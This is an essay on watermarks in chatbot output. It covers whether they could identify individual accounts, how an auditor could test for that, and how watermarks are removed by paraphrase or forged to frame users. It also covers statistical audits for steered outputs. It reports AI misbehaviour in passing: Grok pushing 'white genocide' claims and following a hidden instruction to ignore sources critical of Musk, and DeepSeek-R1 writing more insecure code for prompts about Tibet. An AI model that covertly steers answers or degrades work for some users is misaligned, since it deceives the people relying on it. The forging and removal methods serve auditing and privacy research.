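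Users who combine their outputs can cause the basic method to identify the wrong account. If a text mixes responses from accounts 0110 and 0011, the detector finds the keys for both 0 and 1 at the second and fourth positions. The basic method reads a 0 whenever it finds the key for 0, so it returns 0010, which belongs to an innocent third person. Cohen and colleagues prevent this with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace a leaked film when several reviewers have spliced their copies together. With high probability, the detector then identifies at least one of the people involved and nobody else. The amount of text required grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of people involved.

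If the original watermark is undetectable without its key, the multi-bit version is too, so no practical test on outputs would reveal the account number. The University of Chicago describes the scheme as theoretical work that the team has not implemented.

### A separate key for every account

Personal keys need no new watermark. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure: give each user a key, run the detector with every key, and choose the one with the lowest p-value. If that p-value is p and there are M users, the chance that an unmarked text does at least this well with some key is

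1 − (1 − p)^M

Cohen and colleagues object that checking one key per user would be too slow for widespread detection. For a text of 1,100 tokens, a service with 1.2 billion users would have to do over a trillion keyed calculations. That rules out a public detector that tries every key, but a large provider could do that much computation for one investigation. Fernandez and colleagues also offer a shortcut that gives every user the same list of random numbers with a different starting point, so the detector doesn't have to generate a new list for each user.

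Identifying one of 1.2 billion users takes only 31 bits, but avoiding false matches is harder. If the provider tests 1.2 billion keys at a 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked text will match about 12 million accounts by chance. To keep the expected number of false matches at 0.01, the false-positive rate for each key must be 0.01 / 1.2 billion, or about 8 in a trillion, which requires a z-score of about 6.7.

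For a text with 60% green tokens, z averages 0.2√T, so it reaches 6.7 at about 1,100 tokens. With 80% green, close to the share in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, z averages 0.6√T and far less text is enough:

| Accounts to search | z needed | Tokens at 60% green | Tokens at 80% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 135 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 450 | 50 |
| 1.2 billion | 6.73 | 1,100 | 130 |

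The amount of text needed to identify an account grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so searching a billion times as many accounts takes only about eight times as much text. A provider that has narrowed the suspects to 1,000 customers needs less than half the text of a full search. It can also combine several short posts if it knows that one person wrote them all.

As with ordinary detection, about half of marked texts at these lengths would score below the threshold. Catching 98% of them would take about 1,900 tokens if 60% of the tokens were green.

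The calculation also assumes that z-scores follow a bell curve even far out in the tail. Fernandez and colleagues checked this with a million detection runs on Wikipedia passages and found far more false positives than the z-scores implied. One ordinary passage with a repetitive list had a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which would pass even the threshold for 1.2 billion accounts. With many keys, such a passage could match many accounts at once. They fixed most of the problem by using exact probabilities and counting repeats only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested.

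They then simulated identification with texts averaging 149 tokens. With a threshold that allowed one false positive per million texts, they matched 69% of red-green texts to the right user when there were 10 users and 55% when there were 10,000. They never accused the wrong user, because a threshold that strict also makes a wrong match unlikely.

Multi-bit watermarks have a similar problem. A detector that does not know the account number takes the majority vote for each bit, and the result always looks like a preference, even in human text. Park and colleagues found that an earlier scheme, BiMark, needed a z-score threshold of 4.54 for a 1% false-positive rate with 16-bit numbers and 5.55 with 32-bit numbers. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes separating detection from identification for this reason. Park and colleagues do this by reserving part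 of the watermark for detection, which keeps the threshold near 2.3 but reduces the share of 32-bit numbers recovered correctly from 89.8% to 71.2%.

### Telling accounts apart without the keys

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) report the largest direct comparison of keyed and keyless identification in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, a position paper for NeurIPS. They tested twelve zero-bit watermarks, nine for text (including SynthID-Text) and three for images, with up to 16 simulated accounts, each with its own key.

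A tester with the keys ran every account's detector on each output and chose the account with the highest score, provided the score passed a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. This identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs with every method. Personal keys can therefore distinguish between 16 accounts, but a 1% false-positive rate would be too high to be useful with a billion accounts.

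In the second experiment, the outsider had no keys. The researchers collected outputs known to come from each account and trained BERT, a small language model, to identify which account had produced a text. They used one text scheme, a red-green list with δ = 2 and a context of a single token. With 100 training outputs per account, BERT identified the right one of 16 accounts for 11.3% of new texts, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With 4,000 outputs per account, it reached 73.0%. A similar classifier reached 91.0% on Tree-Ring, an image watermark, but in that test the accounts also differed in the shape and position of the mark.

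The researchers repeated the experiment twice to show that the classifier was using the watermark, once with no watermark and once with the same key for all 16 accounts. Accuracy fell to near chance both times. All accounts had used the same model and pool of prompts, so little else could distinguish their outputs.

A BERT classifier trained to recognise a single account found all 100 of that account's texts but wrongly flagged 48 of 1,500 from the other accounts, or 3.2%. If that account wrote one text in every thousand, the classifier would flag about 32 texts from other accounts for each correct one.

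A classifier can tell whether a provider uses separate watermark keys for each customer or one shared key, if the watermark leaves a recurring pattern and the tester has thousands of outputs from each account. Nemecek and colleagues thought no external test could do this. They are right when the watermark is undetectable, or when the tester has only one text or texts from only one account.

Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may not find thousands of labelled texts by a typical user. But an auditor who controls several accounts can generate as many labelled outputs as needed.

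The single token of context is a bigger limitation. Words such as "the" occur in every paragraph, so a classifier can learn which words a key favours after them. The published SynthID-Text uses four tokens, and most four-token sequences are rare in ordinary prose, so a classifier has much less to learn from. Aremu and colleagues did not try their keyless attack on SynthID-Text. An auditor can make the model write the same context hundreds of times from each account instead of waiting for it to recur.

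### A test with several accounts

The following test is a new proposal that nobody has tried on a deployed model. It combines Desyatirikov's prompts with a comparison that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. Among Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 is a good starting point because it showed a strong pattern in November and refused no requests.

1. Take the forty-digit prompt, in which the model joins up a spaced-out number and adds a fruit. Use four different numbers and vary the last digit of each from 1 to 9, which gives 36 contexts.
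2. Recruit accounts in different countries and on different plans, including some that volunteers have used normally for months. A provider could treat an auditor's new accounts differently.
3. Send exactly the same prompts from every account, in random order over the same hours, with memory and custom instructions off. Collect 200 answers per context from each account.
4. For each account and context, calculate the share of answers that name the target fruit. Subtract the account's average over all 36 contexts. The results are the account's context effects.
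5. Split each account's answers at random into two halves, calculate the effects separately, and correlate them. This split-half correlation shows how well an account agrees with itself.
6. Correlate one half from each account with one half from every other account. Using halves again keeps the amount of noise the same.
7. Shuffle the account labels within each context 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the average split-half correlation exceeds the average between-account correlation by at least as much as in the real data.

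Here is an invented example with six contexts. The numbers are context effects in percentage points.

| Context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A, first half | +20 | −15 | +10 | −25 | +5 | +5 |
| Account A, second half | +26 | −9 | +4 | −20 | +8 | −9 |
| Account B, one half | +14 | −20 | +16 | −19 | +12 | −3 |
| Account C, one half | −10 | +5 | +20 | −2 | −25 | +12 |

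The effects measured in the two halves of account A's data have a correlation of 0.88. Those in the first half have a correlation of 0.91 with account B's, so A and B match about as closely as the two halves of A do. The correlation between the first half of A and account C is −0.07. C's effects are similar in size but unrelated in direction, as a different key would produce.

The real test should have high statistical power. In November, Sonnet 5's context effects were typically about 18 percentage points. With 100 answers in each half, the standard error of a share is at most 5 points, so the split-half correlation should be about 0.93. The correlation between two accounts with the same key should also be about 0.93. If the keys are unrelated and the model has no bias of its own, the correlation should be near zero and would rarely exceed 0.33 over 36 contexts. Desyatirikov's Fable data,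 which had more answers per digit, had a split-half correlation of 0.99.

Comparing accounts avoids the main weakness of the presence test. An unmarked model can produce certain fruits more often after certain digits, but this bias is the same for every account, so it can only raise the agreement between accounts. If the bias were as strong as the watermark, agreement between two accounts with different keys would still be about half the agreement within one account. The auditor also doesn't need to know the exact context length, because the accounts receive identical prompts.

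An auditor with only one account can first run Desyatirikov's forty-digit prompt on Sonnet 5 and compare the results with the published effects for each digit. A close match, together with the change in Sonnet 5 after Anthropic marked it, would suggest that at least two customers share a key. A mismatch would mean little, since Anthropic could have changed the key or the model since November.

### Reading the result

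| Split-half correlation | Between accounts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Equally high, and other evidence shows a watermark | These accounts share a key |
| High | Equally high, with no other evidence of a watermark | Only the model's own preferences, or a shared key |
| High | Clearly lower | Different keys, different account numbers, or different model settings |
| Near zero | Near zero | No mark, too few answers, or a key that changes with every request |

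Different model settings are the main innocent explanation for a clear difference between accounts. Providers test new versions on some users, and a slightly different model could favour different fruits. Repeating the comparison without the watermark would help, as it did for Aremu and colleagues. OpenAI's API option allows this for some of its models. If two accounts differ with the watermark on but agree with it off, separate keys or account numbers are by far the most likely explanation. Anthropic offers no such option, so an auditor of Claude would have to check that the difference persists across several models and weeks.

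If the accounts differ, the answers can also suggest which kind of identifying mark is in use. Four fruits can be divided into green and red in 16 ways. With personal keys, a dozen accounts should show many different divisions after the same context. In the simplest multi-bit scheme, they would show only two divisions, identical except that green and red are swapped, because each context reveals a single bit.

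Multi-bit marks are harder to find when account numbers are similar. If two 32-bit numbers differ in one bit and each context reveals one random bit, there is a 32% chance that none of the 36 contexts reveals the difference. An error-correcting code reduces this risk by making the stored bits differ in more places. In the code that Park and colleagues use for 32-bit numbers, any two accounts differ in at least 8 of the 64 stored bits, so the chance of missing every difference is below 1%. Accounts opened years apart are also less likely to have similar numbers.

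### Accounts and keys the test would miss

Targeted accounts are the most serious gap in this testing. A provider could use one key for almost everyone and personal keys for a few people, such as journalists or suspected criminals. If an auditor tests 20 randomly chosen accounts and all of them match, up to 14% of accounts could still have personal keys, at 95% confidence. The test also can't rule out a personal key for any particular person who did not take part.

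A provider could use a group key, shared by everyone at an employer or in a country, to identify the group without distinguishing its members. Two accounts from the same company would then carry the same mark, so the test needs accounts from different organisations.

If everyone's key changes each night, testers can run all accounts over the same hours to avoid mistaking the change for a difference between accounts. A new key for every request leaves no stable pattern to compare, yet it could identify users more precisely than a personal key, because the provider could log which request used which key.

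Desyatirikov could not rule out that Claude uses a small pool of keys, and such a pool could encode an account number. Cohen and colleagues' method, which builds on an ordinary detectable watermark, would give each account 31 of 62 keys. Averaging over 31 keys would shrink an 18-point effect to about 3 points, so the auditor would need about 30 times as many answers to measure it as precisely. Two accounts whose numbers differ in one bit would share 30 of their 31 keys, so their averages would be almost identical.

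**Watermarks that the prompts cannot reveal** also pass the test. These include undetectable watermarks and ones that the software switches off in predictable text, such as a copied number. In both cases, the test would find no difference between the accounts even if their ordinary prose carried different marks.

If a clear difference between accounts disappears when the watermark is turned off, that would be strong evidence against a provider's promise that its watermark cannot identify anyone. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence for the promise, because the test covers only some accounts and prompts.

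## What an identifying mark exposes and to whom

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to help describe safety problems at work, then posts the text anonymously. If the text's watermark contains an account number or uses a key specific to the account, the post can be traced to the employee.

The provider may already have a log that connects the account to the request. Aremu and colleagues argue that a mark still adds something because it stays in the text wherever someone publishes it, whereas only the provider holds the logs. Etzioni (2026) notes in *Claude is marking its text* that Claude's watermark also stays in copied text.

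An identifying mark can add little for a provider that stores its answers, because the provider can already search them for sentences from a post and find the account. The mark matters more if the provider has deleted the conversation or a customer's contract forbade storing it. It also lets anyone else who holds the keys trace the post without seeing any conversations.

### Who could trace the text

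| Observer | What they need | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The text, the keys and a record of which account has which key | Find the account behind any marked text |
| Authority | Access to the detectors and the same record | The same, without asking the provider each time |
| Outsider without keys | Many texts from a known account, and a pattern that a program can learn | Guess whether an anonymous text came from that account |
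| Thief | The keys, plus the record to put names to them | Trace texts as the provider can, and write new ones that carry a user's mark |

An authority could test a text against one suspect's key or every customer's. Aremu and colleagues worry most about access that continues after the investigation it was meant for. An authority that keeps the keys and the account record could also identify the same people's later texts, including those published outside the provider's service. The researchers show that this is technically possible but do not report a case of it.

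**An outsider** has a harder task, because the classifier that could usually tell 16 accounts apart was trained on thousands of texts from each. A company or news site might publish that many under its own name. A match would link an anonymous text to a known byline, which may not be anyone's legal name. Aremu and colleagues did not test whether paraphrasing prevents this, or whether several anonymous posts by the same person would be easier to identify together.

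A thief with only the keys could group published texts by account without knowing whose accounts they were. A single article published under its author's name would then link that name to every other text in the group. The provider can issue new keys after a theft, but that protects only later texts, since nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

### Tracking dots in colour printers

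Many colour laser printers put a comparable mark on paper. Manufacturers added it to help governments trace counterfeit banknotes, and most buyers did not know it was there. In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, worked out how to read the version in Xerox's DocuColor printers.

The printer covers each page with copies of a small grid of yellow dots, 15 columns wide and 8 rows high. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across and almost invisible on white paper, but they show up under blue light with a magnifying glass. The top row and the first column are for catching reading errors. In the other columns, the seven remaining positions stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so dots at 32, 16 and 2 make 50. Separate columns give the minute, hour, day, month and year of printing. Four more hold the printer's serial number, two digits in each.

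The group decoded the grid by comparing test pages from many printers. Dots that changed with the time of printing had to encode the time, while dots that stayed the same on one machine but differed on another suggested a serial number. An auditor who compares chatbot accounts uses the same logic. The dots were easier to decode because Xerox had not encrypted them. Someone who knows only a watermark's layout cannot read its message if the watermark uses a good key.

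The dots drew wide attention in June 2017, after the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. She had printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site, which published a scan that still contained the dots. Robert Graham, a security researcher, enhanced the yellow in the scan and read a serial number and a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May.

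The FBI's affidavit does not mention the dots, though Graham's reading of them has led many people to assume that they led investigators to Winner. The affidavit describes creases suggesting that someone had printed the document and carried it out, an internal check showing that six people had printed it, and email contact with the news site from Winner's work computer. It is not publicly known whether investigators also read the dots, but the agency's logs were enough to find her without them.

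The case also shows that a mark can reveal information to people who have no access to the logs. Only the agency could consult its records, but anyone who downloaded the scan could work out when she had printed the report and on which machine. Identifying a person from the printer's serial number still requires a record of who used the printer, just as identifying a person from a watermark key requires the provider's account records.

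### How long a mark lasts

Unlike a log, which someone can delete, a watermark lasts as long as copies of the text exist, and anyone who keeps the key can continue to check for it. Editing the text weakens the watermark, often quickly.

OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". It published detection rates for textGrain in October, which Rijo and 樊 report. All of them are for a target false-positive rate of 1%:

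| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, 25% replaced | 17% |

The widely quoted 80% and 17% describe passages of different lengths. For texts of equal length, detection falls from 92% to 17%. Rijo adds that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

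If 100 of 1,000 passages, each 400 tokens long, carry the mark and nobody has edited them, the detector finds 92 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900. After someone replaces a quarter of the words, it finds 17 and still wrongly flags about 9, so roughly a third of the passages it flags are unmarked.

Editing removes the mark faster than it changes the text, because each changed token also disrupts the evidence from the tokens that follow it. In SynthID-Text, which uses a four-token context, a token's evidence survives only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. Changing 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves 59% of the evidence (0.9⁵), and changing 25% leaves 24%.

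Jovanović and colleagues found in 2024 that an ordinary paraphrasing program removed SynthID-Text in more than 90% of attempts, counting only paraphrases that kept the meaning. The texts were about 1,000 tokens long before paraphrasing, which should have made detection easier. They came from an open model that the researchers had watermarked themselves, so the figure may differ for Gemini or Claude. Paraphrasing also doesn't change the provider's logs.

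textGrain, OpenAI's design, may be harder to detect after heavy editing than some of its predecessors. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculate how much of the mark must survive for any detector to find it in a very long text. They assume that, as the text length n grows, the surviving share of marked tokens shrinks as n^(−p) and the chance that the next token is not the most likely one shrinks as n^(−q). Under fixed settings, textGrain remains detectable if p + q is below ½, while Aaronson's rule requires only that 2p + q be below 1.

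With q = 0.4, p can reach 0.1 for textGrain and 0.3 for Aaronson's rule. At 10,000 tokens, these values give surviving shares of about 40% and 6%. These percentages illustrate the trend but are not real cut-offs, because the theory describes texts of unlimited length and ignores constant factors. If the model's uncertainty does not shrink with length (q = 0), the two limits on p are the same.

Detectors can also improve after a text is published, so a later one could find a mark in an archived post that today's detector misses. For example, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector whose miss rate falls faster than that of OpenAI's published method as the text gets longer, if a fixed share of the original text has survived.

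An identifying mark could also survive editing by accumulating over many posts. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a 17% detection rate means that the heavily edited passages average a z-score of about 1.4. Pooling passages multiplies that average by the square root of their number, so the pooled score for 24 passages would average 6.7, the score needed to search 1.2 billion accounts. After about 7,000 words, a personal mark as strong as textGrain could therefore expose a blogger who had rewritten a quarter of every post.

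Anthropic states that a translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word. If watermarks identified individual users, the mark in a translation of the employee's post would identify whoever used Claude to translate it, who may not be the employee.

### Forged marks

Jovanović and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could imitate SynthID-Text's mark. Their attacker collected 30,000 marked responses of 800 tokens, estimated which words the key made more likely in each context, and used another model to write new texts with the same bias. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4 rated the text as good and the detector identified it as marked at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The attack succeeded in 4% of attempts, and in 15% with 90,000 responses. The same attack had succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading red-green schemes.

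These low rates are only partly reassuring, because a forger can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give a 56% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 96% chance at the higher one. The provider can reduce the risk by training a detector on the model's own marked responses, which cut the higher rate from 15% to 5% because the forger's text comes from a different model. A separate test reliably detected statistical clues in forgeries when it had enough text. That test needs the key, so an accused user would depend on the provider to run it.

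A forged origin mark embarrasses the provider, but a forged personal mark could get an innocent customer suspended, sued or questioned by the police. To imitate one customer's key by the method above, an attacker would need 24 million tokens of text from that customer's account (30,000 responses of 800 tokens each). Almost no private user has published that much. A company that runs a public chatbot on its own account is much more exposed, because an attacker can collect the text by asking the chatbot questions.

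Account numbers may protect users from forgery less well than separate keys. In the simplest multi-bit scheme, a forger could use accounts he controls to learn how the key splits the vocabulary, then use a smaller sample of the victim's text to find out which halves to favour. Nobody has tested this attack on a deployed system.

A search of all accounts would probably miss a weak forgery because the threshold for a match is so high. Such a forgery is more dangerous to someone already under suspicion, if investigators test only that person's key and accept a match that would occur by chance 1 time in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

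An attacker may be able to frame a user without forging a mark, by taking a long text the user really did generate, inserting a threat or a libellous sentence, and publishing the result. Most of the original words would remain, and so would the user's mark. The more editing a mark withstands, the more an attacker can add without losing it. The provider's log of the original answer could clear the user, but if the provider has deleted the log, the mark may be the only evidence left. Even a genuine mark identifies an account, not the person who used it, so the text may have come from someone who shares the account or stole its password.

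### The case for traceable text

The victim of a scam or a threat often has only the message. If a chatbot wrote it, an identifying mark could connect it to thousands of similar messages and let the provider close the account behind them, even if the provider has already deleted the conversations. The mark could also clear a suspect by pointing to a different account. Aremu and colleagues accept that provenance checks and abuse investigations need attribution, but they object to using access granted for one case to track people in other cases.

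It is doubtful that such marks would catch much abuse. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told 樊 that textGrain mainly works against people who copy and paste text unchanged, and is ineffective against careful rewriting. Serious offenders can also run an open model without a watermark. An employee who has never heard of watermarks would leave the mark in place, so a hidden identifier would tend to expose careless and uninformed users more often than determined criminals.

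Anthropic and OpenAI deny having built an identifying mark, and no published test contradicts them. 樊 reports that OpenAI's documents go further than its promise about the detector by listing account tracing among the things the watermark cannot do.

Critics of these worries can also point out that many users are already identifiable. The provider has their email addresses and payment details, and the Winner case shows how much ordinary logs can reveal. Writing style can identify people too. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) used only the writing to pick the right author from 100,000 blogs about 20% of the time.

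That argument is weaker for text a model wrote, because the style is mostly the model's. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite a complaint may be doing it to avoid being recognised. A personal watermark would still let anyone who could read it identify them.

### How data-protection law treats a hidden identifier

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and mentions identification numbers and online identifiers. An account number hidden in a text would therefore be personal data for a provider that can look up the account holder. A key assigned to one user should count for the same reason, even though no number appears in the text. Replacing the number with a code would not change this, because under Recital 26 coded data is still personal if someone can use additional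 information to link it to a person.

For everyone else, whether the mark is personal data depends on what they could realistically find out. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that a visitor's changing internet address was personal data for a website operator with legal means of having the visitor identified. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that coded data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The organisation that collected the data must still judge from its own position whether it has a duty to inform people. A newspaper that printed the employee's post would probably not be processing an account identifier, but the provider would be.

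The GDPR would allow such an identifier only if the provider had one of the legal grounds in Article 6. The AI Act is unlikely to provide one, since it requires a mark showing that content is AI-generated, not one identifying the user. Preventing fraud might count as a legitimate interest, but the provider would have to weigh it against its users' interests. Article 5 requires the provider to have a specific purpose for the data and to collect no more than that purpose needs. Under Article 13, the provider must tell users why it collects their data, who receives it, and how long it keeps the data or how it decides that.

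A provider that added the identifier secretly and on its own initiative would very likely break these transparency rules. Article 23 lets EU and national laws restrict the rules for purposes such as national security and criminal investigation, so secrecy could be lawful in some cases. The regulation protects people, not companies, so it would cover a key for each employee but may not cover a single key for a whole firm.

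Article 15 of the GDPR entitles users in the EU to a copy of their personal data and to information about its use, so they can ask a provider whether their outputs carry an account-specific key or number. The reply would be a formal statement with legal consequences if false, but it would not be technical proof.

Aremu and colleagues note that the EU code of practice sets safeguards on what detection services are used for, who can access them and how long they keep data. California's AI Transparency Act restricts the disclosure and retention of personal provenance data, but it covers images, video and audio, not text. Aremu and colleagues want such safeguards to cover the keys and the patterns that outsiders can learn, too.

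According to 樊, China requires providers to put their name or code, along with a content number, in the metadata of generated files. The rule as 樊 describes it does not require an account number, but a provider that logged which user received each content number could trace a file to that user. Unlike a watermark in the wording, this label would be lost if someone copied the text out of the file.

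## Measuring whether outputs are steered

Unlike a hidden account number, steering (undisclosed bias) must change the meaning of a text to have any effect. An auditor can therefore measure it without a key, but needs something to compare the answers with. Suppose a chatbot that has to choose between two laptop brands, A and B, names A in 55% of its answers. That figure alone doesn't show whether the maker of A paid for the preference, the reviews favour A, or the preference came from training.

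### What to compare the answers with

| Comparison | What a difference shows | Innocent causes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, earlier date | Something changed in between | A model update, fresher search results | A bias present from the start |
| Same prompts, other accounts or regions | The service treats users differently | Memory, local search results, a trial of a new version | A bias that everyone gets |
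| Open weights of the same model | The service adds or changes something | Compression, sampling settings, a watermark | A bias trained into the weights |
| Rival models | This model is unusual | Different training data or policies | A bias that the rivals share |

Comparing a model's outputs over time is simple, but the results are easy to misread. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime and initially reported that its accuracy had fallen from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all the numbers had been prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. The model's default guess had changed, but it was bad at the task on both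 dates. Likewise, an auditor who sees brand A's share rise between two dates doesn't yet know why it rose.

Sending the prompts from several accounts over the same hours rules out an update that reaches everyone at once as the cause of a difference, but it doesn't rule out accidents. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a fault that sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got worse answers than others for a while, though nobody intended it. A difference that lasts for months and follows a country or a price plan is harder to explain as an accident.

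If the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, an auditor can run an untouched copy and compare it with the provider's service to tell which behavior comes from the model and which from the service. Yang (2025) did this for WIRED with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*. DeepSeek's own app would begin to answer a question on a sensitive topic, then replace the text with a refusal. Copies run elsewhere lacked that filter, but they still slanted or avoided some topics because that part of the censorship was in the weights. Auditors can't make this comparison for Claude or Gemini, whose weights are secret.

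An auditor can always compare a model with its rivals, but models that aren't steered also differ from one another, so the comparison mostly helps the auditor choose what to examine. If nine chatbots name brand A about half the time and another names it 90% of the time, that one is worth putting through the other tests.

### Testing whole responses

An auditor who doesn't know which topic to suspect can compare a service's complete answers with those from a reference copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem, testing whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

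Their best test uses a very simple measure of similarity. It lays two answers to the same prompt side by side and counts the positions where both have the same character. The auditor averages this count over pairs of answers from the service, over pairs from the reference, and over mixed pairs, then calculates

(service average) + (reference average) − 2 × (mixed average)

Suppose the three averages are 20, 22 and 18 matching characters. The result is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, answers would match across the two sets about as often as within them, and the result would be close to 0. To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor shuffles the labels "service" and "reference" many times and recalculates the result each time, as in the red-green test.

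Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed, watermarked or trained further. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). They then tested commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 combinations of service and model, 11 produced answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

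That share is striking, but it isn't evidence of steering, because a company that stores the weights with fewer digits to save money will also fail the test, and one that adds a watermark may too. A steered model can also pass. If a provider changed only the brand name in answers to laptop questions, a few characters would differ in the answers to one prompt out of many, and the difference could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

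Later methods need fewer queries or are harder for a provider to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The test scores the answer by how highly the reference model ranked its tokens, then finds that score's position among the scores of the reference model's own answers. If the two models are the same, these positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest across prompts. The queries look like ordinary traffic, which matters because a provider that spots a test could answer it with the genuine model.

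*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) monitors models over time using the token probabilities that some APIs report. Requesting a single token repeatedly and averaging its probability was enough to detect one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters how often each appears.

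In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that text-based tests for model substitution need many queries and miss subtle changes, and that ordinary variation between machines can defeat tests based on probabilities. Substitution is even harder to detect when a provider swaps the model in only some requests. They prefer hardware that can prove which model ran.

All of this work tests whether a model is the one the auditor expected. If a provider has steered its model from the first day, comparing the model's answers with its past answers will not reveal the steering.

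### How many answers it takes

When the auditor does suspect something specific, it is better to count it directly. Let p₁ be the share of answers that name brand A in one group, or arm, and p₂ the share in the other. The number of answers needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false positive in one out of 20 comparisons where there is no real difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test misses a real difference of this size one time in five. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 1,560 answers per arm.

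| Share in one arm | Share in the other | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Halving the shift quadruples the required sample size. The last row is the most relevant to advertising, because most products come up rarely and a paid placement could double a small share. An auditor who checks 100 brands at once should lower the significance level to 0.05% to keep false alarms rare, which raises the required sample size from 1,560 to about 3,700.

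The formula assumes independent answers, but a watermark can bias all the answers to a prompt in the same direction. If the auditor sends one prompt 1,560 times to a watermarked model, the watermark key may make "A" more likely than "B" after those exact words in every answer, which would look like steering. The auditor can avoid this by writing hundreds of differently worded prompts and sending each only a few times, so that the key's effects cancel out and a real preference for brand A remains. Whoever classifies the answers should also not know which arm they came from.

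### Biases that wait for a rare prompt

These sample sizes apply only if the auditor's prompts trigger the bias. If a bias affects 1 prompt in 10,000, an audit with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never triggering it. Even if one or two prompts do trigger it, their answers will barely change the average.

CrowdStrike, a security company, reported a bias of this kind in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and counted how often the code had serious security flaws. The rate was normally 19%, but it rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location is irrelevant to the programming.

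By the formula above, about 410 answers per arm are enough to establish a difference of that size if the auditor knows to mention Tibet. If the auditor instead compares the model's answers to random coding requests with those of an unbiased copy, and only 1 request in 10,000 mentions Tibet, the overall flaw rate rises by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Detecting that would take about 36 billion answers per arm. CrowdStrike found the effect because it was looking for political triggers. It suggested that the flaws could be a side effect of training the model to follow the government's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted them on purpose.

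A trigger can also be a fact about the user, such as a stored memory that they are pregnant or in debt. An auditor's new account doesn't have such memories.

### What exposed the known cases

People discovered the best-documented cases without using statistics. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Silberling (2025), in *Grok is unpromptedly telling X users about South African 'white genocide'*, gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. The next day, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, and promised to publish those instructions from then on. The steering was easy to notice because it appeared in unrelated replies. If the instruction had applied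 only when users asked about South Africa, they might have mistaken its effect for the model's opinion.

Two other Grok cases surfaced because the chatbot displays some of its reasoning. In February 2025, users who asked who spread the most misinformation saw Grok's reasoning refer to an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. xAI confirmed the instruction, blamed an employee and removed it. In July, Willison (2025) asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and saw it search X for Musk's posts about it. The system prompt contained no instruction to do so. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and that Grok may have looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify him as xAI's owner. Without the visible search, the answers would have given users little sign of where they came from.

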